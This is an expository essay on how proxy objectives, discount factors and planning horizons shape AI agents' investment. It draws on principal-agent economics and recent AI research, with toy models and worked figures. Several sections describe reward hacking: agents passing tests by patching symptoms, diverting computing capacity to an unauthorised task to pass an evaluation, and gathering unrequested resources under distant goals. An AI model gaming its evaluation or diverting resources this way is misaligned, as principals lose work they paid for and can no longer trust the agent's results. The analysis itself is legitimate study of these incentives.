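# How the objectives designers give AI agents affect investment and time horizons

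## What the principal wants, what the agent is told to pursue, and over what period

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that takes a goal and carries out a series of actions towards it, such as editing files, searching the web, placing bids or sending messages. Economists call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts the *principal*. The principal's payoff is what it gains or loses from the agent's conduct over the whole period it cares about. The agent pursues a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for this payoff, and hardly ever pursues the payoff directly. Whoever sets the proxy objective, by training the agent or by instructing it, is the *designer*. The designer may be the principal, but with commercial agents the two are often different companies.

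Replacing the payoff with a proxy can change how far ahead an agent looks and how much it *invests*, which means giving up results now to be able to do more later. Practising a skill, building a tool and earning a reputation are all investments in this sense. Both effects matter more as agents take on longer jobs, since a program that answers one question and stops has little to invest in.

### A bug fix

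For example, a small company that runs a hotel-booking website might ask a coding agent to fix a bug. The company is the principal. It wants the bug fixed, and it also wants a site that its own staff can still change easily next year. The designers are the AI firm that trained the model and the engineer who typed the request. Together they have given the agent a proxy for what the company wants, something close to "make the tests pass". The agent can make the tests pass by patching the symptom in ten minutes, or by spending an hour untangling the module and writing new tests. The hour is an investment whose return comes in the following months, which the company cares about but the proxy leaves out.

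A similar gap exists in real projects, though it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the objective. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which asks agents to resolve issues from real software projects, score agents on passing existing tests. They do not check whether those tests exercise the new code, or whether the agent wrote adequate tests of its own. The paper examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents. Tests written by the agents raised the share of their changed code under test by an average of 15.6 percentage points in Java and 9.6 in Python. But only 36% of the Java requests that included tests, and 22.5% of the Python ones, showed any gain. The paper also cites research in which nearly a third of agents' accepted changes later needed bug fixes or refactoring.

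That last figure looks less bad when agents are compared with people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days, some made by five commercial agents and some by humans working in the same repositories. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the humans. Differences in training objectives or in ability could explain that pattern.

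### Why designers use stand-ins

The most common reason is that the real payoff arrives too late. Online platforms have had this problem for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their standard problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months from now. Large platforms run ten thousand or more experiments a year, each lasting between three days and three months, and the participants all agreed that they could not wait for the outcome they cared about. They call the short-run number they use instead a *proxy metric*.

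Short-run metrics usually lead to the same decisions as longer-run ones. One analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, found that the decision to launch a change at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. But changes to content quality can have opposite effects in the short and long run. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse test by removing several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, whose activity rose in the first month but was lower after two years. In these cases content quality behaves like an investment, since raising it reduces use at first and increases use later, and a short-run proxy therefore points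 in the wrong direction. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and suspected that the public literature overstates them because they make better stories, but they put changes to content quality at the top of their list of cases where reversals happen.

A designer can use an early signal while allowing for its errors. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), which studies recommender systems whose true reward is delayed, treats early outcomes as imperfect predictors of that reward.

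Other payoffs are never expressed as a number. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use a driving task to show how a designer turns a wish into something a training program can add up. "Drive safely" becomes "minimise collisions", which becomes peak acceleration, or jerk, which a sensor can record. Each step leaves out part of the original goal. For example, a car can run a red light without any sudden acceleration. Shi and Knox list the usual difficulties: no measurable proxy exists, the designer cannot observe it during training, or the agent can game it. To address gaming, they recommend rewarding several proxies together, so that the agent could game them all only by behaving much as the designer wanted.

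Some payoffs are also too complicated to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the proxy for such payoffs as a random approximation to the designer's true preferences that, given those preferences, is independent of the environment in which the agent will act. This means the designer writes the proxy without knowing what unusual opportunities the environment will offer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare reward specifications to contracts between people, since neither covers every contingency. In their comparison the designer is the principal. That only partly fits the booking company, because the AI firm did most of the designing before the company had heard of the product.

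### Training and instruction

An agent gets its objective from training and from instructions. During training, the designer rewards some outputs over others, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the rewarded ones. Hadfield and Koh describe the main varieties of this training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours outputs that human evaluators would score highly, constitutional AI favours outputs that better fit a written set of principles, and ordinary reinforcement learning optimises whatever reward the designer specifies, such as a point for each passing test. Instructions come at the time of use. The company deploying the agent writes a system prompt, a block of text that the user generally never sees, and the user adds a request.

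Designers can change an agent's instructions in a minute, but a training reward shapes the model before deployment, and the model may end up pursuing something other than that reward. Hadfield and Koh write that AI agents are optimisers, but no one can be sure what they are optimising.

Both routes can go wrong in the same way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a single gap between what the designer specified and what the designer meant. In training, the agent learns to exploit a reward function that rewards the wrong behaviour. In use, the easiest plan that satisfies the literal request is one the user would not have accepted. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy by means that do not serve the principal. Underinvestment is usually less conspicuous. The agent that patched the booking site in ten minutes did what the objective counted,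 without cheating anybody, and had no reason to do more.

It also matters whose objective the agent pursues. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, note that many AI contracts charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes. An agent trained to maximise its maker's profit would then have an incentive to produce needlessly long answers. The maker's and client's interests conflict in this case, so no refinement of the proxy will serve both.

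### How far ahead: three different horizons

People use "horizon" for at least three things, and arguments in this field often go astray by sliding from one to another.

The *objective horizon* is how far into the future results still count in the agent's objective. A designer can set it with a cut-off, counting the next three rounds in full and nothing after them. More often the designer uses a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, then:

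value now = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

effective horizon = 1 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps, and a reward ten steps away still counts for about a third of its face value. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is a hundred steps. With γ = 0, only the present step counts, which makes the objective *myopic*. Objectives that stop at the end of the current task or episode are also called myopic. Zhang and colleagues write the objective of an agent in a labour market as a discounted sum of its pay minus its costs. They divide the agent's actions into those that affect this period's jobs and those, such as self-improvement, that bring returns only in later periods. In their model, a lower discount factor makes self-improvement worth less to the agent.

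The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the agent works out consequences, regardless of the period its objective covers. A chess program's objective is the result of the game, but its search may stop a dozen moves ahead. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) discusses planners that consider only action sequences of a fixed length from the current state. It defines a problem's *effective planning window* as the shortest length at which such a planner behaves optimally. Some problems therefore need little foresight even when the objective covers a long period.

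Researchers also use discount factors for planning, which can be confusing. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses one discount factor to judge the agent's performance and a smaller one for planning, because the planner relies on a learned model of the world that contains errors. *POMRL* (2022) applies the 1/(1 − γ) formula to the planner's discount factor and calls the result the effective planning horizon. Giving an agent a long-term objective also does not guarantee that it will plan that far ahead. In an experiment in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard learning algorithm failed once its discount factor went above 0.99, a planning horizon of about 100 steps.

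METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses "time horizon" in a different sense. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. The best models in that paper had time horizons of around 110 minutes. Models have since begun to exceed what the test can measure, and in May 2026 METR added a notice to its page of running measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that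 matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty by the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). METR explains that this is not how long an agent can act on its own, since agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. A long time horizon therefore suggests that a model can follow a coherent plan through a long task, which bears on its planning horizon. It gives no information about whether the agent's objective counts anything that happens after the check.

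### Ten rounds, worked through

In a toy example, an agent either works or trains in each round. If it works, it earns its current skill, s, a number between 0 and 1. If it trains, it earns nothing that round and its skill becomes 1 − 0.9(1 − s), a rule borrowed from the simulated labour market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025). Each round of training closes a tenth of the remaining gap to perfect skill, so each round adds less than the one before. The agent starts at s = 0.2, and the principal cares about ten rounds.

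An agent that never trains earns 0.2 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 2.00. One round of training raises its skill to 0.28 and leaves nine rounds of work, worth 2.52. Two rounds raise skill to 0.352 and leave eight rounds of work, worth 2.82. Three raise it to 0.417 and leave seven, worth 2.92. With a fourth round of training, the total falls to 2.85. The principal therefore does best if the agent trains for three rounds and then works.

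The agent stops training after three rounds. Each round of training gives up that round's earnings, s, and adds 0.1(1 − s) to the earnings of every later round. In the first round, the agent gives up 0.20 and gains 0.08 a round, so it needs at least three more rounds to make up for the loss. By the fourth round, skill has reached 0.417 and more training would add only 0.058 a round. Over the six rounds left after that, the gain would total about 0.35, less than the 0.417 given up.

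Now suppose only the objective changes, so that at each decision the agent counts only the next three rounds. Working in all three earns 0.60, while training first earns 0.56, so the agent works. It faces the same choice in the next round, so it never trains, and the principal gets 2.00. Counting four rounds would be enough to make it train once.

Suppose next that the agent earns a flat fee per job regardless of quality, and that poor work never loses it the next job. Training would lose the agent a fee and gain it nothing, so it never trains, whether the horizon is ten rounds or ten thousand. The principal again gets 2.00.

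An agent can also plan over too long a period. One that counts a hundred rounds does best to train for the first 19 and work for the remaining 81, which earns it 72.2, compared with 20 if it never trains. That plan would suit a principal who also had a hundred rounds, but the principal in the example has only ten and gets nothing, because the agent spends all ten training.

| What the objective counts | Over what period | Rounds spent training | Principal's result in ten rounds |
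|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | The principal's ten rounds | 3 | 2.92 |
| Quality of work | All future rounds, γ = 0.9 | 4 | 2.85 |
| Quality of work | The next four rounds | 1 | 2.52 |
| Quality of work | The next three rounds | 0 | 2.00 |
| Quality of work | One hundred rounds | 19 | 0 |
| Jobs done, at a flat fee | Any | 0 | 2.00 |

A proxy can therefore alter investment through what it counts and through how long it counts it, and fixing one does not fix the other. A longer horizon would not lead the flat-fee agent to train, because its pay doesn't depend on skill. Tying the three-round agent's pay more strictly to quality wouldn't help either, because quality already determines all of it. In practice, reputation links the two channels somewhat. If clients remembered bad work, even a flat-fee agent would have some reason to train, provided its objective ran long enough for the next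 client to matter. The designer could also keep the short horizon and add a bonus for training. This is an example of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards that help a limited agent learn or act better.

Planning is separate from both channels, but a short look-ahead can produce the same behavior as a short objective. If an agent has the principal's own ten-round objective but works out consequences only three rounds ahead, it compares 0.60 without training to 0.56 with training. It therefore never trains, and delivers 2.00 over the ten rounds. Its record of work is the same as that of an agent whose objective stops at three rounds, but the remedies differ. Extending the poor planner's look-ahead to seven rounds would help, and in this problem would do as well as ten, while rewriting its objective would not help.

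The toy example leaves out nearly everything that makes real investment hard to judge. The agent knows its own skill exactly, training always works, and the principal knows that it cares about exactly ten rounds. But the example can still distinguish four views about objectives and investment. The first is that proxies make agents invest too little, because what a designer can measure tends to arrive early and leave out future capability. The second is that a well-chosen proxy serves the principal better than the principal's own payoff would, because agents learn and plan imperfectly and the right proxy can compensate. The third is that short horizons are a useful safeguard, because an agent with distant goals has reason to gather skills and resources that nobody asked it to gather. The fourth is that the problem is bad planning, so an agent with exactly the right objective would still fail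 to invest.

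## The view that proxy objectives make agents invest too little

An agent has limited time and computing power, and it uses them for work whose results count toward its objective. It tends to invest too little because the returns come late, often go to somebody else, and don't show up in tests run at the end of a task. Economists worked out most of this argument for human employees long before anyone applied it to AI.

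### Effort moves to whatever the principal measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which opponents expect would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the employee's personal cost depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so better pay for one task draws attention away from the others. If the employer cannot measure a task at all, the only way to encourage it through pay is to pay less for competing tasks.

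One of their applications is about investment. An employee produces output for sale and also looks after an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers. Expected profit is B(t₁) + V(t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the attention given to each job, B is the receipts from output and V is the change in the asset's value. The employer can measure output, if imperfectly, but cannot measure V. If the employee earns any commission on output, they set t₂ to zero. So if the employer owns the asset and needs both kinds of work, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no commission.

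A fixed wage works here only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will happily work a certain amount of time without extra pay, and will divide that time between tasks as the employer asks. A contractor who owns the asset has the opposite temptation, to spend too much effort on the asset and too little on sales, and so needs strong incentives to produce. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives.

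For a coding agent, a point for each passing test is like a commission on output, and the code that the client's staff must later work with is the asset. The counterpart of a fixed wage would be to train the model less intensively on the tests and rely on its general tendency to do as it is asked, which works only if it has that tendency. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, and this remedy may suit AI agents better. The booking company could have one agent fix bugs and a second, with weaker incentives, keep the code in order.

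### Looking good now

Managers of public companies face a version of the problem that involves time. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models a manager who cares partly about today's share price, which depends on investors' forecasts from current earnings. The manager can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by skipping a project that would have paid off well. Investors cannot see this happening in any particular firm, but they know that managers do it and mark down reported earnings accordingly, so they are not fooled. Managers still do it because investors would mark down the earnings of a manager who stopped, and so undervalue the firm.

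Stein's solution gives the return that a project must promise before the manager will accept it:

1 + required return = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here r is the shareholders' discount rate, π is the fraction of shares the manager will sell at today's price, and α is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast. When π = 0, the required return is r, which is what long-run shareholders want. When r is 10%, π is 10% and α is 0.2, the required return is 47%, so a fairly mild concern with the current price is enough to make the manager reject most good projects.

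This underinvestment affects only investments that investors cannot see. A new factory shows up in the accounts, but extra staff to look after clients just look like higher costs. Similarly, an agent graded on a pull request has some reason to add tests, which the grader can see and credit, but less reason to untangle a module, which mostly looks like slower work and a longer diff. The formula also implies that the better a short-run number predicts the future, the more weight evaluators give it and the more an agent gains by inflating it.

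Reputation has the opposite effect. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) considers a manager with no performance pay, whose output each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Each period, employers pay the manager the output they expect, so a good result today raises their estimate of the manager's talent and therefore all later wages. Early in a career, each result changes the estimate a lot, so the manager works hard. As the record grows, each new result changes the estimate less, and effort falls towards zero.

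If talent drifts over the years, employers never finish learning, and effort settles where

marginal cost of effort = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

with β the manager's discount factor and μ the weight employers keep on their old estimate when a new result comes in. The efficient level is 1. With μ = 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 gives 0.82, a factor of 0.5 gives 0.33, and a factor of 0 gives nothing. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the model and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

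Holmström concludes that career motives can also do harm when the returns to the manager's reputation and the returns to the firm are poorly aligned, and that new managers may work harder than is efficient. He compares this to students working for grades in a school that teaches nothing useful. A proxy that covers future periods can therefore produce too much of one kind of investment, in this case investment in reputation.

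### The agent as a business

Zhang and colleagues build on this work for AI agents that sell their labour. Written out, their agent chooses its actions in every period t = 0, 1, 2, … to maximise

Σₜ δᵗ [ Σₖ p(Z(θₜ, aₜ)) − c(θₜ, aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

The inner sum runs over the jobs k that the agent does in a period, which can be many because an agent can run as several copies. θ is the agent's *type*, a list of its abilities. The action a covers its choices about jobs, such as which to accept and how much computing power to spend on them. Z is the value a job produces, and p is the pay, which can depend only on Z because the client sees neither the agent's ability nor its effort. The cost c is mostly computing power. The action a′ is self-improvement, which adds to this period's cost but raises only later pay, by improving θ.

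An agent with a discount factor δ of zero values only current reward, so it does best not to invest in self-improvement at all. A smaller reduction in δ can have the same effect. Suppose a round of training lowers reward by 1 now and raises it by 0.1 in every later period. The discounted value of the later gains is 0.1δ/(1 − δ), which is 1.9 at δ = 0.95 and 0.9 at δ = 0.9, so the agent trains at 0.95 but not at 0.9. The break-even point is about 0.91.

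Besides giving up training, the agent would stop paying for experiments that reveal what it is good at, looking for new ways to do a job, and working harder than its current contract rewards in order to build its reputation. Zhang and colleagues add that agents can gain some abilities only on real jobs, so an agent may sensibly accept low pay for the experience. A short-horizon agent would turn those jobs down. Chiu and colleagues later gave agents the choice between pay and experience in a simulated labour market.

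The cause here, as with the three-round agent, is the horizon rather than faulty measurement. A training reward that ends with the task is close to setting δ = 0.

### Why unmeasured work gets less effort: the proof

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) turns Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument into a theorem about AI agents. The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The principal's payoff is a weighted sum of all N, with weight wᵢ on dimension i. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The agent has a total effort budget B, which in practice means computation.

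The agent behaves as if it put these *effective weights* on the dimensions:

measured dimension: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the evaluation's reward for dimension i. The agent has partly absorbed the principal's aims, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than those aims, drives its behaviour. Wang and Huang call λ the alignment gap and propose estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

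They then divide each effective weight by the principal's true weight and call the ratio the *distortion index*, D. For an unmeasured dimension, D is 1 − λ. For a measured one, it is λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ), which is always larger because rᵢ is positive. Unmeasured dimensions therefore share the lowest index.

Because the effort budget B is fixed, the agent puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the principal wants. An agent that allocates effort optimally spreads it until the last unit earns the same effective reward in every dimension. Suppose it gave some unmeasured dimension more effort than the principal's ideal plan does. Returns diminish, so the last unit there would earn less than under that plan, and the agent would have to raise effort in the other dimensions until their last units earned equally little. Every other index is at least as high, so no other dimension would get less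 effort than in the ideal plan, and the measured ones would get more. Total effort would then exceed B, which is impossible. Because the ideal plan is the only optimal one, this shortfall must lower the principal's payoff.

In a numerical example, today's work is the measured dimension and investment is the unmeasured one. The principal values them equally, with a true weight of 1 on each, and the evaluation rewards today's work with r = 1. The agent has ten hours, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the agent divides its hours in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

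| Alignment gap λ | Effective weight on today's work | Effective weight on investment | Hours of investment | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.46 |

At λ = 0.5 investment falls by 60%, but the payoff falls by only 5%, because the hours taken from investment still do some good elsewhere. The theorem guarantees a loss but doesn't determine its size. In this example the loss becomes serious only when the agent cares about little besides its score.

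The example also shows that Wang and Huang are wrong to treat D = 1 as the line between too much effort and too little. Today's work has an index of 1 in every row, yet at λ = 0.5 it gets eight hours when the ideal is five. If the reward r is cut to 0.5, its index drops to 0.75, which by their rule means too little effort, but it still gets 6.9 hours. Effort that leaves one dimension has to go to another, so the dividing line lies between the lowest index and the highest. The index is still useful for ranking dimensions by how likely they are to lose effort relative to the principal's plan.

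Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of pairs interact, 10 tools give 19 dimensions and 100 tools give 1,090. With one check per tool, the share of dimensions checked falls from 53% to 9%. The argument holds as long as evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, which seems safe to assume.

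The damage doesn't necessarily grow too. In this model, an agent evaluated on nothing would do a perfect job, because it would put the weight (1 − λ)wᵢ on everything, in the proportions the principal wants. Suppose again that true weights are equal, returns are square-root and λ = 0.5. If each check carries a reward of 1, the principal loses 5.0% of the ideal payoff with 10 tools and 3.3% with 100. If designers instead divide a total reward equal to the sum of the true weights among whatever checks they have, the loss is 10% with 10 tools and 46% with 100. The damage depends on how much reward designers attach to the few things they can measure, which the number of tools doesn't determine.

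### When neglect becomes a disaster

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete proxy can drive the principal's utility arbitrarily low. In their model, a robot changes the state of the world step by step to raise a proxy that covers only some of the attributes the principal values. The principal wants more of each one, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum.

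That need not be a catastrophe. For utility to end up below any chosen level, two conditions must hold. First, for every level of utility, the states that resources allow and that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded (*compact*) set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns will usually ensure this. It is enough that benefits and resource costs add up separately across attributes, that each attribute's benefit per unit of resources falls towards zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, and that the resource cost of one more unit stays above some positive minimum. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough minimum value.

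The philosopher Sven Neth gives a two-attribute example that shows how the principal's payoff depends on the floor, the lowest value an attribute can take. Here x can stand for today's output and y for future capability. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the principal's payoff is x + y, which is highest, at 6.64, when both attributes are 3.32. An agent that maximises x alone drives y to its floor. The payoff is then 4.25 with a floor of 0, −5.7 with a floor of −10, and about −96 with a floor of −100.

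An agent can reduce future capability by leaving a codebase harder to change than it found it. But a company can always throw the code away and pay for a rewrite, which limits the loss to roughly the cost of the rewrite plus the disruption. An agent that never practises keeps the skill it started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result was designed for things like community well-being on a social platform, which may fall very far, so it applies less well to ordinary underinvestment.

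In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to the compactness condition. The condition is too weak to show that proxies do harm, because the outcome depends on the floors and the starting point. In the example, an agent that starts at x = y = 3 lowers the payoff from 6 to 4.25, while one that starts at x = y = 2 raises it from 4 to 4.25. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any payoff with a lower bound, and proxies can fail under such payoffs.

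He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best feasible state always keeps at least one attribute missing from the proxy above its floor. The proxy then leads to a state worse than the best feasible one. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. The proxy then eventually leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing.

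The difference matters for investment. In the ten-round example, the agent that counted only three rounds started and finished with no training. The principal therefore lost nothing it had at the start, so Actual Balance fails. Minimal Balance holds because the best plan included some training. The booking company has more to lose, because its staff can work with the code today. If a long run of quick patches made the code unworkable, no number of fixed bugs would make up for it.

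Sometimes a proxy does no harm. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the payoff is x + 2y and the proxy counts only y, then maximising the proxy also maximises the payoff, whatever the floors on x and y. A principal on the last job of a contract is in this position, because there is nothing left to invest for. Still, Neth thinks that proxy failure is a fairly robust problem in the long run. The best remedy he offers is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, but he concedes that this is hard when the effects arrive late, as the effects of investment nearly always do. When Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking, activity rose in the first month, so anyone judging by that month would have seen no reason to stop.

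### When a misaligned objective changes nothing

An agent with a faulty objective can still behave just as its owner wants. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Bank for International Settlements, 25 November), works out when this happens. In the model, firms give computing capacity A to an AI agent, which puts some of it into useful work and can divert an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The agent's objective is the firm's expected profit plus a *proxy score* from the unauthorised task, ψ log(1 + b/b₀), which is worth nothing to the owner. The parameter ψ sets how heavily the score counts, and b₀ sets how quickly the gains from extra diversion shrink.

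The first unit of diverted capacity adds ψ/b₀ to the score and costs the firm some income. If the lost income is at least as large, the agent's best choice is to divert nothing. When no other agents divert either, this comes to

ψ ≤ γTb₀A^(γ−1)

where γ measures how strongly output responds to useful AI work and T is a productivity term. With Pinter's illustrative numbers (A and T at 1, γ at 0.2, b₀ at 0.1) the threshold is 0.02. An agent with ψ at 0.01 has a misaligned objective and no occasion to act on it.

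This is consistent with Wang and Huang's theorem because the two models differ in what the neglected or favoured activity is worth. Wang and Huang's principal wants some effort on every dimension, so any distortion in the weights shifts the agent's effort. Pinter's owner wants no effort on the unauthorised task, so the ideal amount is already the minimum, and a small distortion isn't enough to make the agent start the task.

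Falling wages also weaken the incentive to divert. As agents divert more capacity, firms have less use for human workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable. Pinter calls this price discipline. He contrasts it with the risk that widespread diversion causes a common loss, such as a security breach that spreads between firms. This loss cuts profits but doesn't affect the agents' proxy scores, so expecting it makes diversion relatively more attractive to them.

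The two forces can produce more than one outcome from the same objective. At ψ = 0.023, the numerical example has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. When ψ is between roughly 0.017 and 0.020, zero diversion is an equilibrium, but agents may also divert heavily if they all expect each other to. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with little diversion. This is weak evidence that diversion would be small, as he more or less says.

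The lesson only partly applies to investment, because the "investment" in Pinter's model is the owners' spending on AI capacity, and the agents do not build up skills. His threshold still suggests that an agent whose objective gives real weight to the owner's profit can be modestly biased towards its score without neglecting useful work. This could protect investment only if the profit in the objective included later years.

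### The step from unmeasured work to future capability

Most of these models are static or treat the future as a single lump. Wang and Huang analyse one period and leave learning and reputation to later research. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employee chooses effort once. They had shown earlier that this model gives the same answer as one in which the employee adjusts effort continuously as results come in. But they think the single-choice model is best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and it represents the asset's whole future by one number, V. Aghion and Stein (2008) come closer to a dynamic model. They treat a firm's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem and study how that choice interacts with the way stock market investors judge the firm.

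The static results therefore may not apply to future capability. In Wang and Huang's model, effort on an unmeasured dimension never raises the score. Investment often raises it later, because a skill learned this week improves next week's measured work. This is why the agent with the full ten-round objective trained even though training itself was not rewarded. The static model also fixes the effort budget, whereas a good tool or a new skill lets the agent do more with the same computation.

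In principle, then, an agent will still make an unmeasured investment if the returns reach it as measured results within the period its objective covers. But the agent has to see the connection. All of these models assume that it optimises well, whereas some researchers think that agents lack the competence to invest rather than the motive. The argument that agents underinvest is strongest when the returns go to somebody else. The coding agent that patches the booking site and never works on it again gains nothing from cleaner code, no matter how many of its future jobs its objective counts.

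## The view that the best objective to give an agent is not the principal's own payoff

The models in the previous section assume that the agent pursues its objective well. If so, the principal gains nothing, and usually loses, when that objective differs from the principal's payoff. But real agents learn from limited data and look only so far ahead. An agent with these limits may learn or invest more when it pursues a different objective, and a designer who knows the limits can choose that objective deliberately.

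### Learning and choosing in an X-ray classifier

The clearest recent case is image classification. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) finds that training a program on the human's objective did not give the best results by that objective in either of the two applications it tried. Engineers commonly build the human's objective into the *loss function*, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For example, if a doctor reading chest X-rays considers missing a case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the engineer makes pneumonia cases count 99 times as heavily as the others. The paper calls the assumption that this gives the best results the aligned learning premise.

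They explain the failure by separating the classifier's two jobs, learning from the pixels how likely the patient is to have pneumonia and choosing what to report given that probability. The 99-to-1 ratio is right for choosing, because it leads the classifier to report pneumonia whenever the probability is above 1%, but it weakens the incentive to learn.

The standard penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. Weighting multiplies this by 99 for pneumonia cases. If the classifier has learned that the true probability of pneumonia is q, its best output is

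without weights: p = q

with weights: p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

With weights, the classifier outputs 97.7% for an X-ray with a 30% chance of pneumonia, 99.0% for one with a 50% chance and 99.6% for one with a 70% chance. The output barely changes with the chance of pneumonia, so estimating that chance more accurately barely reduces the penalty.

Suppose the classifier puts a large set of patients at 50%, and further learning would split them into two equal groups, at 30% and 70%. Without weights, that split lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.611, a gain of 0.082. With 99-to-1 weights, scaled to average 1 over two equally common classes, the loss falls from 0.0560 to 0.0527, a gain of 0.0034, or about a twenty-fifth as much. Raising all the weights together wouldn't help, because engineers would have to shrink the training steps to match.

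At very low probabilities, the weighted loss can reward learning more than the unweighted loss does. If the patients start at 1% and learning splits them into groups at 0.2% and 1.8%, the reward is about 10% larger. The doctor's decision also changes in this range. A doctor who treats everyone above 1% has no use for the difference between 30% and 70%, so one could argue that the weighted loss rewards exactly the distinctions the human cares about. The likely problem is that a neural network learns in small steps and has to make coarse distinctions before fine ones, and the weighted loss gives almost no reward for the coarse ones. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training might give better incentives where the early learning is very easy.

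### What the image experiments found

Autor and colleagues trained a deep neural network on chest X-rays and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For each dataset, they weighted one class 99 to 1. For the photographs, they chose the class the model performed worst on, because it was already near perfect on the others. In another X-ray run, they weighted every class by its rarity.

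They compared two ways of using the weights. The first trained a model on the weighted loss. The second trained a model without weights and then applied the formula above to its outputs. They ran each method five times and scored both on the weighted loss, which only the first had trained on. They also scored the final classifications by the human's own payoff, which counts a correct answer on the chosen class 99 times as much as any other correct answer.

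| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Human's payoff, weights in training | Human's payoff, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
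| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
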